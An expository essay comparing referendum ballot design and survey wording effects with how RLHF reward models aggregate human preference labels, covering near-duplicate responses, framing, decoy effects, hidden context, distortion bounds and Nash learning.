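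Only 49% of people who intended to vote against the new law ranked the old law first, so a vote against did not always mean that the voter preferred the old law. In the whole sample, 61% ranked the old law last, so at least 61% preferred the new law to it, although the new law lost the referendum. The sample includes people who did not vote, which may explain some of the difference. But people could also vote against the new law in the hope of getting it amended, and the government did add six policy rules afterwards.

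The ranking of the version with stricter data rules alone varied most between voting methods. It had the fewest first choices, so the alternative vote would have eliminated it first, but it came second on approval and on the Borda count. Coombs' method, which eliminates the option with the most last places, removed the old law first. Stricter rules with oversight won under both elimination methods, with 61% and 52%.

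Wagenaar wrote the two middle options, based on the public debate, so she had the agenda control that her study examines. Both included the stricter data rules, so someone who wanted only better oversight could not choose that. Respondents may also have been drawn to the middle of the list, and no campaign had attacked the middle options, as one would have in a real referendum. Some answers were inconsistent, with 12% of people who intended to vote for the new law ranking the old one first. The survey is good evidence that the yes-or-no ballot hid a popular compromise, but weaker evidence that the compromise would have won a real vote by such margins.

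### The Venice Commission's preference for yes or no

The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, on constitutional law. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (Council of Europe, 2022) recommends questions that voters can answer with yes, no or a blank vote, and rules out open questions that need a more detailed answer. This advice is part of a requirement for clarity, which the commission considers crucial to voters' freedom to form an opinion. The code also says voters should not have to accept or reject unrelated provisions as a package.

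The code allows two exceptions. A parliament that opposes a citizens' proposal but wants to move in the same direction may put its own version to the vote at the same time, and a ballot may offer two or more alternatives. In either case, a proposal should pass only with an absolute majority, and voters must be able to choose the status quo. If several proposals win a majority, the code suggests choosing the one with the most votes, asking a further question, holding a run-off or using ranked votes. Under these rules, no option would have passed in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power, where the three options received 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9% of the vote.

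Clarity is a good reason to define each option precisely, but two options are not always clearer than four. In the Brexit referendum, "Leave" was an easy answer to understand, but it was very hard to tell what policy it meant.

### Responses that no model wrote

AI developers have more control over the options than most governments do, because their own models usually write them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad, and every sampled response is a list of pros and cons. An annotator who thinks a good adviser would first ask about the person's family can only pick the better list.

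A reward model might still give the response she wanted a high score if, on other prompts, annotators preferred responses that asked questions. But the language model also has to produce that response. If a response starts with a probability of one in a million and training multiplies its odds by 148, as in the earlier example of a strong push towards high scores, it will appear only about once in 6,800 attempts.

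Halpern and colleagues explain that sampled responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each appearing in many slightly different forms. The number of versions of an answer depends on the model and the developer's filters as well as on what people like. They also note that majority preferences between responses can form a Condorcet cycle, which a reward model's scores cannot represent.

### How near-duplicates change the scores

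Similar options take votes from each other in a referendum where people mark only one. When a reward model is trained, near-duplicate responses can change which of two other responses scores higher. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, the share of comparisons that each wins against the other candidates. Adding copies of a response therefore makes comparisons against it count for more in the other responses' scores.

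Suppose 100 annotators compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Sixty prefer romance to art, 60 prefer romance to food, and 70 prefer art to food. Romance wins 60% of its comparisons on average and art wins 55%, so romance gets the higher score. The developer adds two more descriptions about food that are almost identical to the first. Romance still wins 60% of its comparisons, but three of the four descriptions compared with art are now about food, so art's average rises to 62.5%. Art overtakes romance, although no annotator has changed her mind and 60 of them still prefer romance to art.

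*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turned this into a formal test. Two responses are approximate clones if they are very close by some measure, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent them. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one moves every existing score by no more than δ and gives the two similar responses scores within δ of each other. The test assumes that the data match the population's true preferences. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method fails even then, so sampling error cannot explain the failure.

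Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In their illustration, the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth response 0.1 away from the third, the third response's weight falls to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. The other two weights change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, a little more than the third response's original 0.375, and this excess shrinks as the two get closer.

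In the Paris example, if the three descriptions of food together had the weight of one, art's average would return to 55% and romance would lead again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method passes their test, as long as each annotator values similar responses similarly.

They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o-mini had written. The same model simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates put art first. Under the weighted method, the averages hardly changed.

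The experiment confirms that the problem can arise with real text, but it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a dataset built to contain clones. Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is. Their proofs also assume many comparisons between every pair of responses, but in practice most responses appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses before training, which would give each group more comparisons.

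Under this weighting, an odd response that resembles nothing else in the data may get a large weight because it represents a large region of possible text, even if hardly anyone would want to read anything in that region. The method also depends on how the developer measures the distance between responses. Halpern and colleagues say this shifts the work from finding duplicates to deciding when two responses count as close. Responses that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug can differ by a single character. If the measure put them close together, the guarantee would no longer hold, because a doctor would value them very differently.

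## How wording, order and question format change the answer

People's answers can depend on how a question presents the same two options. In a framing effect, changing the wording changes the answer. In a context effect, adding a third option changes which of the first two people prefer. In a format effect, people choose one option over the other but give the other a higher price or rating.

### The same options in different words

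In 2014, Scottish voters answered yes or no to "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The Scottish National Party had first wanted the question to begin "Do you agree". By 2021, many opponents of independence wanted voters to choose between remaining in the United Kingdom and leaving it. *Would the Scots vote for independence?* (Ford, Johns and Garry, 2021) tested all three wordings on a survey panel sample of 2,837 people (Sceptical Scot, 2021), giving each person one at random. Support for independence was just over 50% with "Do you agree", about 48% with the 2014 wording and below 45% with "remain or leave" (The Herald, 2021). The difference between the highest and lowest figures was only just statistically significant, but it could decide a close vote.

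One likely cause is acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, which is strongest in people without firm views. "Remain" would also have reminded Scots of the side most of them took in 2016. Ford and colleagues caution that such experiments show the direction of an effect better than its size, because voters in a real referendum would have a long campaign to think. But the campaigns would also take their names from the question, so its wording could influence people long before they saw a ballot paper.

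The British government originally planned to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with yes and no as the answers. The Electoral Commission, which assesses referendum questions, had tested a similar question in 2013. Some voters thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2015). The most neutral version tested named both remaining and leaving, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013). The Commission recommended that version in 2015, after interviewing voters and taking advice from campaigners and plain language experts. Measuring a bias that voters don't notice takes an experiment rather than interviews.

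Two polling companies ran experiments on the wording of the EU referendum question, described in Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum*. ICM found that the lead for staying in the EU fell from 18 points with "yes or no" to 10 with "remain or leave". ComRes found that a similar change cut the lead from 27 points to 18. Rentoul, in *How much difference does the wording of a referendum question make?*, adds that more people answered "don't know" to the second version, and suggests that attitudes to the EU may not have been firmly held.

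However, a larger experiment found no effect from changing which side was "yes". In YouGov's *The effect of changing the EU membership option from 'Yes' to 'No'*, more than 2,300 people said whether the UK should remain, and more than 2,300 others said whether it should leave. Staying in led by 7 points in the first group and 8 in the second. If "yes" had gained the pro-EU side 8 or 9 points, that side should have lost about twice that when "yes" meant leaving. Acquiescence therefore probably doesn't explain the ICM and ComRes results. Chance may explain part of them. If each version went to about 500 people, the standard error of the difference between the leads would be about 6 points.

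A tendency to disagree can also affect the result. TheArticle's *What's in a referendum question?* reports a ComRes poll on whether people would rather leave the EU without a deal or have Jeremy Corbyn, then Labour leader, as prime minister. When the statement favoured leaving without a deal, 44% agreed and 33% disagreed. When it favoured Corbyn, 27% agreed and 51% disagreed. Leaving without a deal was ahead both times, but its lead grew from 11 points to 24. People who hated both outcomes could disagree with both statements, so some "disagree" answers may not have been votes for the alternative.

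Wagenaar found a much larger difference in an experiment on Dutch motorway speed limits in March 2020, when the limit was 130 km/h. One group of 265 people chose between 120 and 130, and 68% chose 120. Another group of 312 voted yes or no on 120, where "no" meant keeping 130, and 83% voted yes. For a limit of 100 km/h, support was 50% in a direct choice against 130 and about 70% in a yes-or-no vote. Wagenaar had expected an explicit "no" to help the existing limit, but support for keeping 130 was lower in the yes-or-no votes. Some people may have said yes to any limit they could accept, even if they slightly preferred 130. The yes-or-no group also considered both 120 and 100 and knew they could approve both, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

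Describing a survey question about a price as a referendum can change the answer. *Is Referendum the Same as Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation?* (Polome, van der Veen and Geurts, 2006) compared yes-or-no questions about a price with and without an explicit mention of a referendum. Estimated willingness to pay was significantly higher when the question mentioned one. People may answer more truthfully when they imagine a vote that counts, or the word "referendum" may make them feel they ought to support a public cause. The difference alone does not establish which estimate is more accurate.

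Annotators' choices also depend on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, collecting coins and heading for a goal. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. In some settings, changing only the question significantly shifted people's choices towards one of these standards. A developer who asks "which is better?" leaves annotators to pick the standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system.

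### Order and length

The order of the options matters most when people have little reason to prefer one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

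When options differ in ways people care about, order usually has a smaller effect. When Wagenaar reversed the list of speed limits for half of the respondents, the largest shift was about 8 points, and no difference was statistically significant. But on a ballot where people could approve as many limits as they liked, 120 km/h beat 100 km/h 52% to 48% in one order and lost 44% to 46% in the other.

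The order of the options also affects AI judges. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked GPT-3.5 to compare each pair of responses twice, swapping their positions the second time, and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. Ties made up 47% of the results. If a developer had asked only once, each of these ties would have been recorded as a preference.

Randomising the order removes most of the distortion caused by position. Suppose response A is ahead by 1.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it should win 75% of the time, and appearing on the left adds 0.5. If A is always on the left, it wins 83% of the time and the estimated gap is 1.6. If it is on the left half the time, it wins 74% overall and the estimated gap is 1.04, close to the true 1.1. But an individual label still depends on where the responses appeared.

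Length is harder to deal with, because a longer response may be better. Wu trained a reward model on a well-known set of human preference labels and found a weak correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. When Wu randomly reversed 30% of the training labels, the correlation rose to 0.29, which suggests that a reward model relies more on length when its labels are less informative. Bansal and colleagues, using different data, found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or GPT-3.5 had judged them. To separate bias from quality, a researcher would have to compare versions of a response that differ in length but have the same content.

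### How a third option can change the first choice

Suppose an annotator scores four responses to a medical question from 0 to 10 on accuracy and clarity.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 1 |

If she cares equally about accuracy and clarity, A and B are tied. C is worse than A on both, so she should never pick it, and adding it should not change her choice between A and B. But C is better than B on accuracy. Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982 that adding an option like C makes people more likely to choose A over B, which is called the attraction effect.

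One explanation is that people pay attention to how options rank on each attribute. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a model based on such ranks can produce the effect. In a simple version with only A and B, A ranks first on accuracy and second on clarity, and B is the reverse, so they tie. When C is added, A keeps its ranks, but B falls to third on accuracy. A's ranks now add up to three and B's to four, so A is ahead, although neither response has changed.

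Adding D instead of C produces the compromise effect. D is extremely accurate but almost unreadable, so A becomes the middle option, which people tend to favour. Adding up each option's ranks for accuracy and readability can't explain this, because A, B and D would all total four. A common explanation is that choosing a compromise is easier to justify.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one fixed score, so the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. Suppose people split 50–50 between A and B, and adding C changes the split to 58% for A, 38% for B and 4% for C. The estimated gap between A's and B's scores then goes from zero to 0.42, and no pair of fixed scores can produce both results. The rise in A's share also rules out any random utility model in which an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives. In such a model, everyone who picks A from three options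 would also have picked it from two, so adding an option can never increase A's share. *DeepHalo* (2026) instead gives each option a base value plus adjustments for the other options present. In the attraction effect, C's presence adds to A's value.

However, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the attraction effect appeared when experimenters described options with numbers, but generally not when people saw pictures or experienced the options themselves. Huber and two co-authors replied that researchers should not expect the effect when people already have strong preferences or fail to notice that one option is worse than another. Annotators may often fail to notice this because they read prose rather than tables of scores.

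*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the opposite of the attraction effect in an AI model that assigns customers' banking questions to categories. A decoy similar to a wrong category took support from that category, much as similar ballot options split the vote, and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. On questions where the original categories were close, adding an ordinary decoy changed the model's top choice in 14% to 16% of cases, and adding a near-copy changed it in 31%. Fixed scores for each option can't explain these results either.

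When an annotator sees only two responses, there is no third on the screen to act as a decoy. But some developers ask annotators to rank several responses at once and then split the ranking into pairs. An annotator's preference for A over B may then have depended on seeing C, although the stored label includes only A and B.

### Choosing, pricing and rating

Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered preference reversals in 1971 by asking people about pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The other offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Each bet paid about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one.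 The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but the reversals persisted when people played for real money.

The usual explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price for a bet, and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. A yes-or-no question about one bet, a choice between two bets and a request for a price can therefore each favour a different feature of the bets.

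Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that comparing options side by side can reverse people's preferences. He asked students how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one or $20 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

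Pairwise labels come from side-by-side comparisons, but a chatbot's users normally see one response. An annotator may prefer a response because it cites eight sources and the other cites five, which a user would never notice. Comparison can also help annotators spot an error they would miss when reading either response alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparison misled AI judges, which favoured the more assertive of two equally good responses.

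Surveys that ask what people would pay for something show how large format effects can be. *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995) reports interviews with 2,897 visitors to the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland at risk of flooding from the sea. One group stated the most they would pay in extra tax each year to protect it. The others first said yes or no to a randomly chosen amount between £1 and £500. The interviewer doubled the amount after each yes and halved it after each no, for up to three answers in total, then asked for the person's maximum.

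| Question | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| "How much?" | £67 |
| First yes-or-no answer | £140 |
| Maximum stated after a series of yes-or-no questions | £75 |

The last two figures come from the same people, asked a few minutes apart. The £140 depends on the tail of the fitted curve, and cutting the curve off at £500 reduces it to £111. Bateman and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap, and give more weight to the finding that, at each price, a larger share of people said yes to that amount than named that amount or more when asked an open question.

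The difference could be strategic, since people who name their own figure may understate it in the hope that others will pay, or give only a guess at their share of the cost. But strategy doesn't easily explain the influence of the first price. In the series of questions, doubling the randomly chosen first price raised the typical final figure by about 30%. People who started at £100 typically finished with a figure about 2.4 times that of people who started at £10. The starting price contained no information about the wetland, so this is good evidence that being asked about a price moved people's answers towards it.

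In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found a similar conflict in judgements of AI responses. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of them, with "equal" allowed. The researchers checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of cases, while in another 45% one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Different people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1%. Most of the disagreement between formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement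 between judgements.

Their test of trained systems is more persuasive. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. When people compared the picks directly with a reference system's responses, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%. When people judged by ratings instead, the advantage disappeared. With 553 test prompts, the 6-point difference is only suggestive. But a developer who trains and tests a system with the same format could mistake a good fit to that format for a better system.

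### Badly measured values or newly made ones

These results may mean that people have stable values and that the questions measure them badly. If so, a better question or a statistical correction should make answers more consistent across formats. Slovic argued instead that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In that case, there may be no earlier value to measure.

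People give stable answers to some questions. In Wagenaar's experiment, those who voted separately on speed limits of 100 and 120 km/h also chose between the two, and fewer than 1% contradicted themselves. When the options were more complicated, such as a lower limit only at rush hour or only on certain routes, nearly 12% did. Speed limits are familiar, and most drivers prefer either a higher or a lower one, but a combination of times and routes takes more thought.

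Judgements of AI responses appear less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". A random utility model with stable values would predict this pattern, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

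Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their own answer was switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of those pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they had to explain why it was better. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants gave an explanation without mentioning that anything was wrong. One participant had chosen an answer saying that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

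This experiment is good evidence that people can invent reasons for a choice they did not make, but weaker evidence that they had no preference in the first place. The page showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, and some may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a technical fault. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations described the response the participant had originally chosen.

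Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistent answers come from people who have no preference to measure, while others come from people who can reasonably see the same thing in more than one way. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which suggests that there was no preference to measure. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have reasonably seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to a lack of preference and 32% to reasonable differences in view, but these shares describe only inconsistent answers and depend on the researchers' own judgement.

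Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. These findings suggest that inattention, which could explain many of these cases, doesn't explain all of them.

Developers would need different remedies under the two interpretations. If annotators have stable values, better instructions should make the labels more accurate. If they construct their preferences, the instructions help determine those preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips by a particular standard, and their choices then followed it closely. The researchers describe this as changing how people express their values, but not the values themselves. That description is convincing for a game with a fixed points system, but less so for a question such as whether an answer about abortion is fair.

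### Why one answer cannot reveal the effect

Some of these effects occur only with certain kinds of question. Acquiescence requires a statement or proposal to agree with, so it affects yes-or-no questions and agree–disagree scales but not a choice between A and B. A price stated in the question can pull answers towards it. Comparing options side by side affects pairwise labels and rankings, while decoy effects require at least three options.

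Wording affects every format. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harm ratings, from 0 to 100, for pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. The finer scale recorded the size of the inconsistency, though it did not prevent it. A yes-or-no format with a cut-off at 50 would have recorded the Kanye West ratings of 87 and 54 as the same answer, "yes".

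As with the wording of the wetlands survey, researchers can't detect any of these effects from a single answer, and random assignment lets them detect the effects only for the group as a whole. Suppose support is 50% with one wording and 45% with another. The share of people whose answers depend on the wording could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. It would be 95% if half the population would say yes only to the first version and another 45% only to the second. So YouGov's result doesn't prove that no one's answer depended on the wording, because switches in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

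Asking the same people twice can show how each person's answers change, although people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would cost much less than repeating them all.

Collecting more labels through the same interface would only make the estimate of a distorted preference more precise. Checking a reward model's accuracy on test labels, as is usual, may not reveal the problem either. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on data with some labels randomly reversed, then tested them on unaltered labels. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Unlike these random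 errors, a bias from the wording or layout would normally affect the training and test labels alike, so a reward model that learned the bias would score better on the test.

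## Adding up binary answers from people who disagree

Even if careful wording removed all of these effects and every annotator reported exactly what she preferred, annotators could want different things, and the developer would still have to combine their conflicting answers into one score for each response. In a referendum, the published rule is that the option with more votes wins. Reward model training also follows a voting rule, but only as a by-product of how the scores are fitted.

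### The voting rule inside a reward model

As in the Paris example, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons that each wins. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof of the ranking result, assuming unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response.

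Training looks for the scores with the lowest average loss. At that minimum, a tiny change in r(y), the score of response y, makes no difference to the loss. Working out the slope of the loss shows that this happens only when

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where z is a random alternative and σ is the logistic curve. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts y will win, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r. Nothing in the proof requires the annotators to agree, or their answers to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

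A response can earn a high Borda score by being fairly acceptable to many people, even if few like it much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three equally common types of annotator who value summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
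| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the highest Borda score but the lowest average value. Their Borda lead corresponds to a gap of only 0.013 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it would barely change a trained model, but the change would be in the wrong direction.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four answers. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, but the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. But the researchers used a choice model to infer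 the values from how often people gave each answer, so the averages have the same weaknesses as any estimate of preference strength based on choice rates.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so they cannot set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can break even the most basic guarantee of a voting rule. When scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can score one response below another even though every annotator prefers it, because the accuracy lost on that pair is outweighed by accuracy gained elsewhere.

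### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit of value each and the other 20% better off by 50 units each. Mentioning it then adds 9.2 units per user on average but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

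Borda scores do rank responses by average value if hidden context affects every response in the same way. More precisely, people's deviations from each response's average value must be independent between responses and follow the same distribution, whose shape must meet a mild condition. In the Pell Grant example the distributions differ, because income affects the value of information about the grant far more than the value of most other advice.

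Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone. They also prove that Borda scores can give the wrong order even when, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average value. The earlier Paris example shows how this can happen. Romance won every majority vote, but art overtook it on Borda score once there were three near-identical descriptions of food. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving little weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, because serving the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

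Borda scores also give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose an annotator likes A best, B second and C least, and expects A and B to finish close together at the top. If she marks C as better than B, she lowers B's score and helps A.

The researchers tested a remedy on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which standard applied to each label. The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. This happened for 52.4% of the prompts when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 3.7% with the harmlessness labels alone and 25.1% with both.

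The researchers' remedy is to estimate a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, and the developer can rank responses by the low end. In the better of two versions, this cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both sets of labels. The experiment shows that hidden context can do damage and that a reward model can partly detect it. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values, and the researchers tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them.

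### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the Paris example with three descriptions of food, romance beats all four other responses and art beats only the three about food, so romance returns to first place.

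A 51–49 split now counts as much as a 99–1 split, which removes the labels' only indication of how strongly people feel.

How much taking a majority changes the rule depends on the number of annotators per pair. If 60% of the population prefers A, a majority of three random annotators will choose A 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it 85% of the time. With one annotator per pair, there is no majority to take, so the Borda result applies.

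### Identical votes, different welfare

Even a developer who knew every win rate exactly could not always tell which response was better. Suppose that one third of annotators favour A by 4 on the Bradley–Terry scale and two thirds favour B by about 1.05. The first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second picks it 25.9% of the time, so A wins

⅓ × 98.2% + ⅔ × 25.9% = 50%

of all comparisons. The reward model gives A and B equal scores. Yet A is better by (4 − 2 × 1.05) / 3, or about 0.63, on average, if a unit means the same for everyone. If the larger group favoured B by 1.5 instead, B would win 55% of comparisons and get the higher score, although A would still be better by 0.33.

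The logistic curve causes this problem because it flattens out as preferences get stronger. Raising a preference from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of choosing the better response, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Averaging choice rates therefore gives too little weight to people who feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that, unless the curve is a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates and differ in average welfare, even with only two responses to compare.

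A 50–50 split can also come from a population where nobody cares, or from one where half strongly favour A and half strongly favour B. If the two sides feel equally strongly, A and B have the same average value in both populations, so a developer who wants only to maximise the average doesn't need to tell the populations apart. The difference does matter to anyone who cares about inequality. If one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest, their averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first because nobody gets only 1. Single comparisons from anonymous annotators may not reveal which response is which.

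### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value a developer can lose this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 5 means the method may deliver only a fifth of what was possible.

They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows her own Bradley–Terry model. She picks A over B with probability σ(c × (value of A − value of B)), where c measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. If c is 10, a person who values A 0.1 more than B picks A 73% of the time. If she values A 1 more than B, the largest possible difference, she picks it 99.995% of the time. The first tenth of that difference therefore affects the vote almost as much as the other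 nine tenths.

Their proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose that c is 10, that 4.8% of people value A at 1 and every other response at 0, and that the other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50. A's average value is 0.048, about five times that of any other response, but if each person answers only once, the labels don't distinguish A from the rest. A developer can only guess, and with many responses the guess will almost certainly miss A.

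In general, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) × (1 + exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−c)),

which is close to c / 2 unless c is small. RLHF does worse. If the developer lets training move the language model as far as it likes, RLHF's distortion is at least about c when c is large, and never more than the square of the expression above. With c at 10, the unavoidable distortion is 5 and the ceiling for RLHF is 25.

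These figures are finite only because people choose inconsistently. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, the distortion of Borda's rule would be infinite. The bounds also hold only if c is the same for everyone, so they do not cover cases where some annotators are more careful than others.

The same results apply to public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked AI model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

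### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. It uses a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns probabilities to the responses instead of picking a single winner. A lottery might choose A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. If we draw one response from a maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, and ask a random annotator which she prefers, the maximal lottery wins at least half the time.

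If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In a Condorcet cycle, it divides the probability among the responses. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25%. Against A, for example, the lottery loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 20 points when it draws C, and these cancel because the two draws are equally likely.

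A language model is already a lottery over responses, because it can give different responses to the same prompt. Nash learning trains the model to produce responses that are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model, in practice by comparing its responses with those from versions of itself. The method doesn't reduce preferences to one score per response, so it can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

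The welfare guarantee holds because the trained model must win at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the model with the highest average value. It can do this with a lower average value, because large differences in value affect votes less, for their size, than small ones, but its average must still be at least about 2 / c of the highest. The guarantee holds however the developer samples the comparisons. It also holds when the developer limits how far training can move the model, if the comparison is with the best model within the same limit.

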